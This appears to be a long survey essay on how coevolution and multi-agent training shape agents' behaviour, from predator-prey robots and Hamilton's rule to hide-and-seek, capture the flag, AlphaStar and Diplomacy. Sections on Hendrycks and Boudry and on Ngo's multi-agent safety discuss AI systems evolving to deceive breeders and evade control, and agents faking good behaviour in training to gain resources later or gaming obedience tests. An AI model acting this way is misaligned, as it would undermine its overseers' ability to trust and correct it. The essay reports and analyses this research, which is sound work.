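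The hall of fame helped less when the prey had a camera covering 240 degrees. The prey could then improve their escapes instead of switching strategy, and both populations got better without a hall of fame, facing only the best opponents of the ten preceding generations. Adding a hall of fame raised the historical scores further, but in direct contests the robots bred with it tended to lose to those bred without it, although results varied a lot between runs. Nolfi and Floreano's explanation is that each new opponent has less influence as the collection grows, so there is less pressure to counter the other side's current behavior.

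A league adds opponents trained to find weaknesses. DeepMind used a league in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The main agents played current and stored opponents, and more often faced those that beat them. DeepMind also trained exploiters, some of which played only against the main agents. An exploiter only had to find a flaw, which the main agents then had to fix, so it didn't need to be good at the game in general.

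The number of opponents a league needs depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games and found that they were all shaped like a spinning top, where height is playing strength and width is the amount of cycling at that strength. The top is narrow at both ends and wide around the middle, where many styles of decent play beat one another in cycles. A small population can go round such a cycle indefinitely, but if the population already covers the cycle, a newcomer that beats every member must be stronger.

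Nolfi and Floreano's robots may have been playing a game in which strategies keep cycling even at high levels of skill. In most of their set-ups, a specialist evolved from scratch could easily beat even the best champions. They suggest that some games may have no strategy that is good against every opponent. Cycling in such games happens because the best available reply changes with the opponent, not because coevolution has malfunctioned.

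### Programs that fight over memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much old opponents matter when a language model writes the contestants. It used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one computer's memory. Each warrior tries to make the others crash, for example by planting an instruction that kills any process that runs it. GPT-4.1 mini, with its weights frozen, wrote and revised the warriors, and an evolutionary search kept the best one of each behavioural type.

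The score rewards a warrior for staying alive and for outliving others. At each moment, the survivors split a fixed amount of credit. In a duel worth two points, a warrior that crashes halfway through gets 0.5 and its opponent gets 1.5.

Imitation alone gave the model little skill at Core War, probably because the game's language is rare in the model's training text. A warrior it wrote without evolution beat 1.7 percent of human-written warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human ones. Together these specialists beat or tied with 96.3 percent of the human warriors, but the average specialist did so against only 27.9 percent. Training against a single opponent had again caused over-specialisation.

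In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior to defeat the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles, trios in which the first warrior beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Evolving each warrior against ten earlier champions instead of one cut the number of cycles by 77 percent. However many champions they evolved against, later warriors also did better on average against human-written programs they had never faced.

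Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, champions from different runs behaved more alike in later rounds, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the eyes of mammals and insects, which evolved separately for similar uses. The effect was weak and did not appear in every run. All the runs used the same language model, so its tendencies may have contributed, but they were present from the first round and would not by themselves explain why the runs grew more alike.

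The best warriors tended to start many threads, or parallel processes, because an opponent then has to stop every one of them. The score did not reward threads, and the search kept warriors with many threads separate from those with few. Starting threads was useful against most opponents, and a behavior like that is more likely to last than one that exploits a particular opponent.

### Which habits last

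Whether a habit lasts therefore depends on how many of an agent's opponents keep rewarding it. With the payoffs in the earlier example of promise-keepers and promise-breakers, agents that train only against a hall of fame do better by keeping their promises as long as more than 60 percent of the stored opponents remember broken promises. This holds even if every agent in the current population is forgetful. But if forgetful champions keep entering the hall, the share of opponents that remember will eventually fall below 60 percent, and breaking promises will again work better.

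Nolfi and Floreano point out that some skills, such as avoiding walls, help a robot against any predator, so a sudden change of strategy that loses them is unlikely to spread. For this reason, they expected a richer environment to reduce cycling, and they tested the idea with five arenas that differed in size, shape and obstacles. Performance rose significantly in some runs, but the average improved only slightly, and only for the first 20 generations.

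A habit that depends on opponents is harder to interpret. Noble and Watson evolved strategies for Texas Hold'em poker, keeping a strategy unless a rival did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. One of the resulting strategies never bluffed, but this is not clear evidence of honesty, because it check-raised 11 percent of the time. Check-raising means declining to bet and then raising after someone else bets, a standard way to hide a strong hand. Noble notes that success in poker depends heavily on who else is at the table. Bluffing might have been profitable against opponents that folded more readily.

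Cycling may also select for the ability to change strategies. If the best strategy keeps alternating, lineages do well when their offspring can switch with few mutations. Nolfi and Floreano speculate that evolution could then produce individuals that switch within their lifetime, choosing a strategy to suit each opponent. Their experiments did not test this, because the robots could not learn. A robot that could switch would use both racing and sitting still as tactics, and a test against only one kind of predator would reveal only one of them.

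## Signalling robots that evolved to help, conceal or mislead

Robots that look for the same food can either share what they find or hide it. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots to test which of these evolves under different conditions. The arena was three metres square, with food towards one corner and poison towards the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, from the colour of the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

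The robots could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not itself affect a robot's score, but attracting other robots could lower it, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot's neural network had 30 connections with random starting strengths, so the robots did not start with any behaviour copied from humans.

Floreano and colleagues varied the make-up of the colonies and how they chose parents. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 best robots out of 1,000 or all 200 members of the best 20 colonies. Under the second method, a robot gained nothing by outscoring the rest of its colony. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, then did the same with the blue lights disabled.

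### Honest and misleading lights

Honest signals evolved in colonies of clones under both ways of choosing parents, and in colonies of unrelated robots when the researchers selected whole colonies. In all three cases the robots scored higher than robots without lights.

When whole colonies of clones competed with each other, they evolved one of two codes. In 12 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The food code scored higher on average, at about 260 against 197. Even so, no population changed codes in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have ruined the communication.

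Misleading signals evolved when unrelated robots competed as individuals. In all 20 runs, the robots tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 they were still attracted to blue light. These colonies did worse than colonies with no lights.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots kept approaching blue light after it stopped being a reliable sign of food because it had been one earlier. Early robots flashed at random. Once they had evolved to gather at the food, most of the blue light came from there, and robots that approached it did well. Robots could then draw competitors away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this explanation.

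### Why the robots never went completely dark

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots competing as individuals. They measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.12 by generation 16, while the robots were still flashing more or less at random. It then fell steeply until about generation 46, because robots that lit up near the food attracted competitors and left fewer offspring.

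The robots never entirely stopped lighting up near food. Doing so puts a robot at a disadvantage only if others respond. As the light became less informative, the robots evolved to respond to it less, which weakened selection against lighting up. Eventually mutation produced new signallers about as fast as selection removed them. The direct evidence for this mechanism is modest. Selection against light near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

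Mitri and colleagues also cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its usual value after generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the light was as informative as before because more robots were finding the food, which made up for each one lighting up less.

Weak selection left the population mixed. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. Evolution had mostly produced concealment, but anyone who tested a single robot from the second group might have concluded that it had made the robots honest. The concealment was not quite deception, since the remaining light still gave the other robots some guidance to the food.

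### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why relatives help each other at a cost to themselves. Helping spreads when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. A gene for helping loses c copies through the helper but gains r × b copies through recipients that carry the same gene. If b is 3 and c is 1, the gene breaks even at r = 1/3. At r = 0.5 it gains 1.5 copies and loses 1, so selection favours helping. At r = 0.25 it gains only 0.75, so helping dies out.

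Hamilton's rule is hard to test on animals because nobody can measure b and c exactly. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used simulated robots so that they could set both values. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. For each item, a robot's neural network determined whether it kept a reward of c or gave it up so that the other seven could split a reward of b. They set r, the relatedness within a group, by cloning robots. In a group with seven clones and one unrelated robot, 42 of the 56 possible pairings of helper and recipient are between clones, so r is 0.75.

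Waibel and colleagues evolved 20 populations for each combination of five levels of relatedness (r) and five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), 500 populations in all. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing drifted to very different levels across populations. Hamilton's rule held even though many mutations had large effects and some changed foraging and sharing together, which breaks the assumptions behind the rule's usual derivation. The experiment kept one simplifying assumption, that the benefit of sharing an item did not depend on how many other robots shared.

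Among unrelated robots, sharing stayed close to zero even when the benefit was a hundred times what the sharer gave up, because no benefit is large enough to favour sharing when relatedness (r) is zero. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) reports a similar result for robots in pairs, where clones evolved to help each other but unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance.

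The robots in Waibel's experiment couldn't recognise clones or remember past encounters, so a robot bred among clones would share just as readily with unrelated robots. Its sharing would pass the test of changing the opponents and count as a value. But if its descendants were then placed in groups of unrelated robots, Hamilton's rule predicts that selection would remove the sharing over the following generations.

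### Copies of one AI model

A company can run thousands of copies of a language model with identical weights. It is reasonable to say that relatedness, r, is 1 between them if whole models compete with each other and the success of any copy leads people to run more copies of that model. In that case, a copy that gives up one point so that another gains two adds to the success of the weights they share.

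But r counts only the differences that selection acts on, relative to the rest of the competing population, rather than overall similarity. Two models trained further from the same base may have nearly identical weights and still be unrelated in whatever the further training changed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, all the agents in a run used a model with the same frozen weights while their harnesses competed, so the shared weights did not make them related in Hamilton's sense. Relatedness can also come from learning. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) notes that robots may reduce their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share information.

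Hamilton's rule describes the outcome of selection over many generations, and an individual agent need not follow it. Today's chatbots have not been through that kind of selection. If two copies of the same chatbot help each other, the more likely reasons are their instructions and what people have written about loyalty.

Agents with identical weights do not necessarily cooperate. In self-play, a chess program does not let its copy win, because one side's gain (b) never exceeds the other's loss (c) and training rewards each side for its own result. Designers who want cooperation can give a whole team the same reward, as OpenAI did with its hide-and-seek agents.

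### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that evolution will make advanced AIs selfish is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a set of lecture slides by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2024) that shares its title with his 2023 paper.

1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour. "Selfish" covers both egoism and nepotism, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, or that of its kin, at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this.
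2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. AI systems vary, new versions resemble old ones, and developers copy some versions more than others. Companies and armed forces are under pressure to adopt whatever works best, and an agent with fewer scruples has more options. If it cares only about not getting caught, it can do everything a law-abiding agent can do and also break the law when nobody is looking.
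3. Future AI agents will therefore have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises, since the second says only that natural selection "may" dominate.

The Lausanne experiments partly support the first premise. Selection made robots mislead each other in one of the four combinations of relatedness and selection level. The colonies of clones also fit Hendrycks's argument, because clones that help each other are nepotistic by his definition. The colonies of unrelated robots that were selected as wholes are harder to reconcile with it, because they also signalled honestly.

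Cooperation can also evolve because no other strategy works. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes robots that earned points by pushing tokens to a wall. When every token was too heavy for one robot, they evolved to push together in all 20 runs. When the arena also contained light tokens, unrelated robots always evolved to specialise in those, because a light token earned the robot that pushed it as many points as a heavy one and was easier to move.

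### People outside the group

The robots' honest signals helped only their own colony. The colonies never met, so the experiments can't show how the cooperative robots would have treated outsiders. A population of AI agents could be honest with each other but indifferent to people, or could cooperate to exploit people.

Hamilton's rule gives people little reason to expect help from AI agents, because people share none of the variants that selection among those agents would favour. In the groups of seven clones and one unrelated robot, the unrelated robot got an equal share of whatever the clones gave away, but only because they couldn't tell it apart. People may not benefit in the same way, because a language-model agent can often tell a person from another agent.

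The colonies of unrelated robots suggest that selecting on the joint results of people and AIs would be a better prospect. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) presents a speculative version, in which humans and AI evolve into a single evolutionary individual, much as separate cells once combined into complex ones. Hendrycks doubts that group selection would protect people. He argues that once people add nothing to a group, groups made up only of AIs will do better, just as the robots stopped pushing together when they could gain as much alone.

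### Developers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object mainly to the second premise. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that predicting behaviour requires knowing who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, and can be expected to weed out those that look deceitful or hungry for power. On this view, Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that AIs will evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

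Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision, would be a grave danger.

Boudry and Friederich's answer on deception is less convincing. They object that the claim that a selfish AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Deception would have to evolve over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Ofria's digital organisms are at least a partial counterexample, because they evolved to mislead their breeder without having selfish intentions first. Ofria did notice and eventually stopped them, as Boudry and Friederich would expect,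 but he could simply watch the replication rate, and developers have no equally simple measure of honesty.

The same dispute resumed in 2026, when *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) warned about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Its authors think breeding could fail too. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that thousands of years of breeding made farm animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence makes it better at deceiving people and escaping control. Imperfect control also selects for systems that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

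Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have become vastly stronger over decades without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose chess moves, while developers select language-model agents for their ability to write code and operate computers. Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so many people shape which versions spread. Boudry compares this to the many farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan, and argues that their differing tastes make it less likely that AIs will all evolve towards one selfish type. But differing tastes offer little protection if everyone shaping the models rewards winning.

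In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The systems did not evolve this ability, but evolution outside human control would require it. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also relied on outward behaviour, without knowing genetics. But he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh complain that nobody has defined a measurable point at which a system becomes evolvable enough to need special controls.

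A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives in the biological sense because its genes spread when the trick works. Boudry argues that a chatbot that misleads a user has no such stake, because its future copying does not depend on whether the lie succeeds. It is only continuing a pattern from human text. That may be true of a model trained mainly by imitation. But in a system that copies whichever agents win their contests, lying that helps an agent win also helps it get copied.

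## Hide-and-seek and capture the flag: aims the reward did not name

OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, with a reward that depended only on whether a seeker could see a hider. The agents learned to build forts, climb ramps and ride on top of boxes. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) presented the results as evidence for what Leibo and colleagues had named an autocurriculum earlier that year.

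Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40 percent of the game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders got +1 at each step if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents learned by self-play, with no human games to copy. Six strategies appeared in turn:

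1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers dragged ramps to the forts and jumped in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders took the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the fort.
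6. Hiders locked all the boxes they weren't using.

Reaching the fourth strategy took 31.7 billion steps of simulated play over 34 hours. Only two stages appeared in a less varied game, with one agent on each side, no walls, and the same boxes and starting positions every time. Baker and colleagues doubt that the full game has more than six stages, so it was probably not open-ended.

Riding on boxes, or "box surfing", was possible because agents in the simulation moved by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and gripped it could therefore push both along. According to Quanta Magazine, the team had expected hiding, chasing and forts, but not box surfing. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Packt Hub lists other exploits, including hiders that used flaws in the contact physics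 to remove ramps from the arena and seekers that launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The agents could not tell a flaw from an intended rule, and they were rewarded in the same way for using either.

### New strategies for the same reward

Hiders learned to build forts without any change in their reward. In a variant where hiders could also score by eating food while hidden, they built their forts around the food. In another, seekers scored by collecting food and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in, rather than walling off the food as Baker and colleagues had expected. A preference for shelter, which the original game might suggest, would not easily explain why these hiders built walls around their opponents.

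The hiders in these variants were trained from scratch, so the experiments show that training follows the reward. They don't show whether a hider trained in the original game would keep building forts after forts stopped earning reward, and that would be better evidence of a value. Baker and colleagues retrained their hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. These agents did better than untrained ones on three of the tasks, but were slightly slower to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder. This is weak evidence about what they valued, because the researchers reset the last layer of each network and supplied a new reward.

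### Capture the flag, where selection tuned the rewards

In DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents, selection acted on something closer to a value. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained on a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players could also tag opponents, and a tagged player dropped any flag they were carrying and was sent back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes won.

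Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, here by 1 percent per step, and the agents took 15 steps a second. A reward ten seconds away therefore counted about a fifth as much as an immediate one, and a win five minutes away counted for practically nothing. The agents needed more frequent rewards, and the researchers used evolution to set their size.

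The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team score. Each agent had its own list of 13 numbers, w, giving the internal reward for each event. Two loops ran together:

inner loop: change the agent's behaviour to maximise E[Σ γᵗ · w(eventₜ)]

outer loop: change w to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins

The sum runs over the steps t of a game, and γ is the discount, 0.99. In the inner loop, which was ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learned to do whatever its own list rewarded. In the outer loop, which was evolution, the system occasionally compared an agent with another from the population. If the first agent was doing badly enough, it copied the other's network, reward list and learning settings. Each copied number then had a 5 percent chance of rising or falling by a fifth. The new version played 1,000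 games before it could change this way again.

The agents' rewards changed as the population improved. Early in training, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Agents often followed a teammate midway through training, then mostly stopped. Towards the end they defended their home base more, which fits the larger penalty for conceding.

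Tagging an opponent is only a means to winning, but selection made it more rewarding in itself because agents that found it rewarding won more often. Evolution made sugar pleasant to people in much the same way. However, the designers had decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, and selection adjusted only how strongly each one counted. Each reward changed by a fifth of its value at a time, so it could never change sign, and no agent could evolve to enjoy being tagged.

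Some evidence suggests that these aims persisted outside the contest. Jaderberg and colleagues put pairs of trained agents on new maps with no opponents, and the pairs still fetched an average of 37 flags per match. A simpler version of the agent fetched 23 when trained with evolved rewards and 14 when trained on Quake's standard points. The difference may reflect better navigation and teamwork as much as a stronger attachment to flags.

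The agents also beat experienced human players and could play alongside people they had never met. But after six hours on a fixed, complex map, two professional game testers could win consistently by avoiding the routes the agents preferred. When the map changed every game, the testers won only a quarter of the time.

### Evolving a reward for other agents' success

All 13 events in capture the flag concerned a contest between teams. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a similar pair of loops to study when agents would evolve to care how others were doing.

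The experiments used two five-player games in which an agent scored a point for each apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from a reservoir, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players who pick too quickly ruin the orchard for everyone. Each agent's total reward was its own score plus an internal reward, which a tiny neural network computed from every player's recent points. Evolution set the network's weights, so another player's success could raise an agent's internal reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

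Whether this produced cooperation depended on who played together and on who shared a reward network.

| Matching | Internal reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No apples in Cleanup; about 400 in Harvest, the yield when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible |
| Random | One per agent | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better than random matching |
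| Cooperators with cooperators | One per agent | Very high scores in both games |
| Random | One shared by all five players, selected on the group's total | Equally high scores |

With random matching and separate networks, an agent whose internal reward rises when others succeed cleans the reservoir while the others eat, so it has fewer copies in the next round. Matching cooperators with each other solves this, because each cleaner also benefits from the others' cleaning. But matching alone did not help agents without an internal reward, because they had never learned to cooperate.

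Matching by cooperativeness also needs a signal that agents can't fake. In Cleanup, the researchers ranked agents by time spent cleaning in the previous game, which could be read directly from the simulation. Agents that deal with strangers rarely have such a reliable signal.

Players that shared a reward network did not need such a signal. In each game, all five players used the same reward network but had separate networks for choosing actions. Selection acted on the action networks according to each player's own score and on the reward network according to the group's total, much as it had acted on whole colonies of signalling robots. A generous reward network made all its players generous, so none of them could gain by being selfish while the others were generous.

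The evolved rewards differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup network as simply rewarding an agent for other players' success. Harvest produced a more complicated network with large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because an agent there also had to respond to players who were taking too much. Calling both networks altruistic hides this difference, and the experiment did not show how agents trained with either network would treat players in another game. The agents also knew one another's scores perfectly, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise or even deception as a next step.

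### Evolved rewards since 2025

Training in capture the flag copied an agent's learned skills along with its rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of its behaviour came from each. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) separated the two. Its simulated prey and predators inherited four numbers, which set how rewarding it was to eat, to move, to see prey and to see predators. Each newborn started with a random neural network and had to learn everything else. Animals reproduced if they ate enough and were not caught first, without an explicit fitness function.

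In many cases, prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which amounts to an inborn fear. An individual can't learn this fear from being eaten, so it helps to inherit it. But in two of the five runs, most of the prey evolved an attraction to predators and a strong attraction to other prey. In a third run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One stayed in groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away sharply from predators. The two coexisted for millions of steps, although the fearful lineage eventually became larger.

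These are among the clearest examples of coevolution producing values without human data, since prey in each lineage shared likes and dislikes even though each learned separately how to act on them. They also show that the same rules can produce opposite values. Prey had a stronger fear of predators with larger mouths, which caught them more easily, but no fear of harmful pits in the ground. Unlike predators, the pits did not move or kill outright, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

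*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes building Hamilton's rule into the reward. Each agent receives its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, weighted by relatedness, so how much agents cooperate depends on how closely related they are.

Other recent systems use a language model to write the rewards, so human text again influences what the agents learn. In most of them, people still choose the task. *LERO* (2025) has a language model revise the reward functions of cooperating agents after each round of training. In one case, the model replaced a single bonus for reaching a target with bonuses of 15, 8 and 4 at increasing distances. *R²E* (2026) has a language model combine the two best reward functions found so far, and requires each component to correspond to a clear behaviour, such as avoiding collisions. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental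 Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead searches for how an agent's mix of rewards should change as it trains.

*Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that has no fixed task. One language model studies the population and suggests new objectives, and another writes them as code. The system trains an agent on each objective, then scores every agent on every objective. An objective survives if its own agent scores higher on it than every other agent and random play. For example, if an agent trained to hold many cards scores 8 on that objective and an agent trained for something else scores 9, the system drops the objective.

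This rule favours objectives that are learnable and distinctive, whether or not anyone would want them pursued. The resulting behaviour was still useful. On ten card tasks fixed before evolution began, a controller that learned to switch between the evolved agents did better after 10,000 games than agents trained from scratch did after 20,000. Bolouri and colleagues also found that the final populations were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model.

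### Ngo's prediction

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo considered what would happen if this kind of training produced artificial general intelligence. He predicted that the agents' most intelligent behaviour would not be directly rewarded, because much of the pressure on them would come from one another. Agents rewarded for gathering food might invent ways to communicate or form coalitions, and those skills would matter far more than the food.

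Hide-and-seek supports this prediction on a small scale, but it gives less support to Ngo's further suggestion that behaviour may not depend much on the particular reward. Agents learned to build with boxes under several rewards, but the reward determined whether they walled in themselves, the food or the seekers.

Ngo worried most about motives that help in almost any contest, such as amassing resources. Suppose an agent acquires that motive during long training, and people then briefly train it to run a company without hoarding. It could lose the motive or work out that behaving well for now will get it more resources later. Ngo thought the second more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the motive means removing a goal that training had reinforced all along. The growing reward for tagging in capture the flag shows how a useful means can become an aim, but those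 agents gave no sign of hiding that aim.

Ngo proposed training agents to obey people from early on. One commenter on his post objected that obedience could fail in the same way as the company training, with agents learning to follow instructions only because it keeps them alive. Ngo replied that timing might matter, and that obedience training could begin a fifth of the way through rather than at the end, with instructions that often conflict with what the agents already want. Another commenter pointed out that agents would find ways to pass an automatic test of obedience without obeying. For example, if the test for "jump" measures time off the ground, they may climb trees. Agents could also pose as the human voice to get others to bring them food, which would select for agents that distrust any order not in the exact form they are used to.

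### Kinds of motivation

Oliver Sourbut, who built on Ngo's work in 2021, distinguished several ways motivations can differ. A direct motivation, like the prey's fear of predators, exists before an agent has any experience, while experience shapes an indirect one, as upbringing shapes what people want. A modular motivation occupies a separate part of the system, while a diffuse one is mixed in with everything else. The reward lists in capture the flag were modular, so the researchers could plot them. The networks that chose the actions were much harder to read. In one network, Jaderberg and colleagues found a neuron that was active only when a teammate held the flag, but this shows the agent's knowledge rather than its motivations.

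Sourbut also distinguished reflexive motivations, which trigger practised responses, from deliberative ones, which guide a search through possible plans. He considered agents trained like the hiders to be reflexive unless they had learned to plan internally without anyone noticing. Deliberative motivations concerned him more, because an agent that plans can find new ways to pursue an old aim in situations its training never covered.

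## Diplomacy, StarCraft and driving: learning with and without human data

In 2017, DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero by self-play, starting from random moves and using no human games. For comparison, it trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports how often each network's first choice matched the professional's move in positions from professional games. The imitating network matched it 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero and 51.3 percent for a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

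Professionals often disagree with each other, so the imitator's score is a fairer benchmark than 100 percent. AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, came most of the way to that score in predicting professional moves. The gap would probably have been wider if the imitator had trained on professional games instead of amateur ones.

AlphaGo Zero was nevertheless much stronger than the imitator, which it overtook within a day. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version later won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same algorithm but also used human data. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Three hours into training, it greedily tried to capture stones, as a human beginner does, but it did not learn ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early,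 until much later.

An AI is at no disadvantage in Go if it plays unlike a human, because Go is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A balanced game of this kind has a strategy that does not lose on average whatever the opponent does, and self-play can approach it without any information about the opponent's habits.

### StarCraft, where self-play alone got nowhere

DeepMind's AlphaStar had a harder search problem, because a StarCraft II player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and a game runs to thousands of steps. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) measured the benefit of human data by adding it in stages and rating the resulting agents on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

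| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. Starting from imitation made the agent much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. Adding a penalty for departing from human play, measured as KL divergence from the imitating network, raised the score by another 380 points, enough to win about nine games in ten against the agent trained without the penalty.

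Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but building them takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and an agent that builds them but uses them badly does worse than before. An agent experimenting at random will almost never learn to build aircraft and use them well. The penalty keeps the agent trying strategies that people use.

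So the human data was there to help AlphaStar win, and any human habits it preserved were incidental. The full system, trained in a league, was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. The comparison used shortened training on one map with one pairing of races, so it doesn't show whether a much longer run would still need human games. Another team trained agents to play Dota without data from human games, but relied on experts to design intermediate rewards.

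### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever holds 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and they rarely make much progress without help from other players' units. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, the survivors share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. Three players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66, 23 and 11 percent.

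Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA at Facebook without data from human games. On each turn, a network proposes sets of orders for every player. A search looks among these for an approximate Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain much by changing only their own. DORA plays its own strategy from that equilibrium, and training moves the network's proposals towards the equilibrium.

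Many turns in Diplomacy have more than 10²⁰ legal actions, so good moves are easy to miss. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which France is strong against all but two Austrian actions, which random sampling would find about once in a million tries. DORA therefore also tests small changes to orders that already look good.

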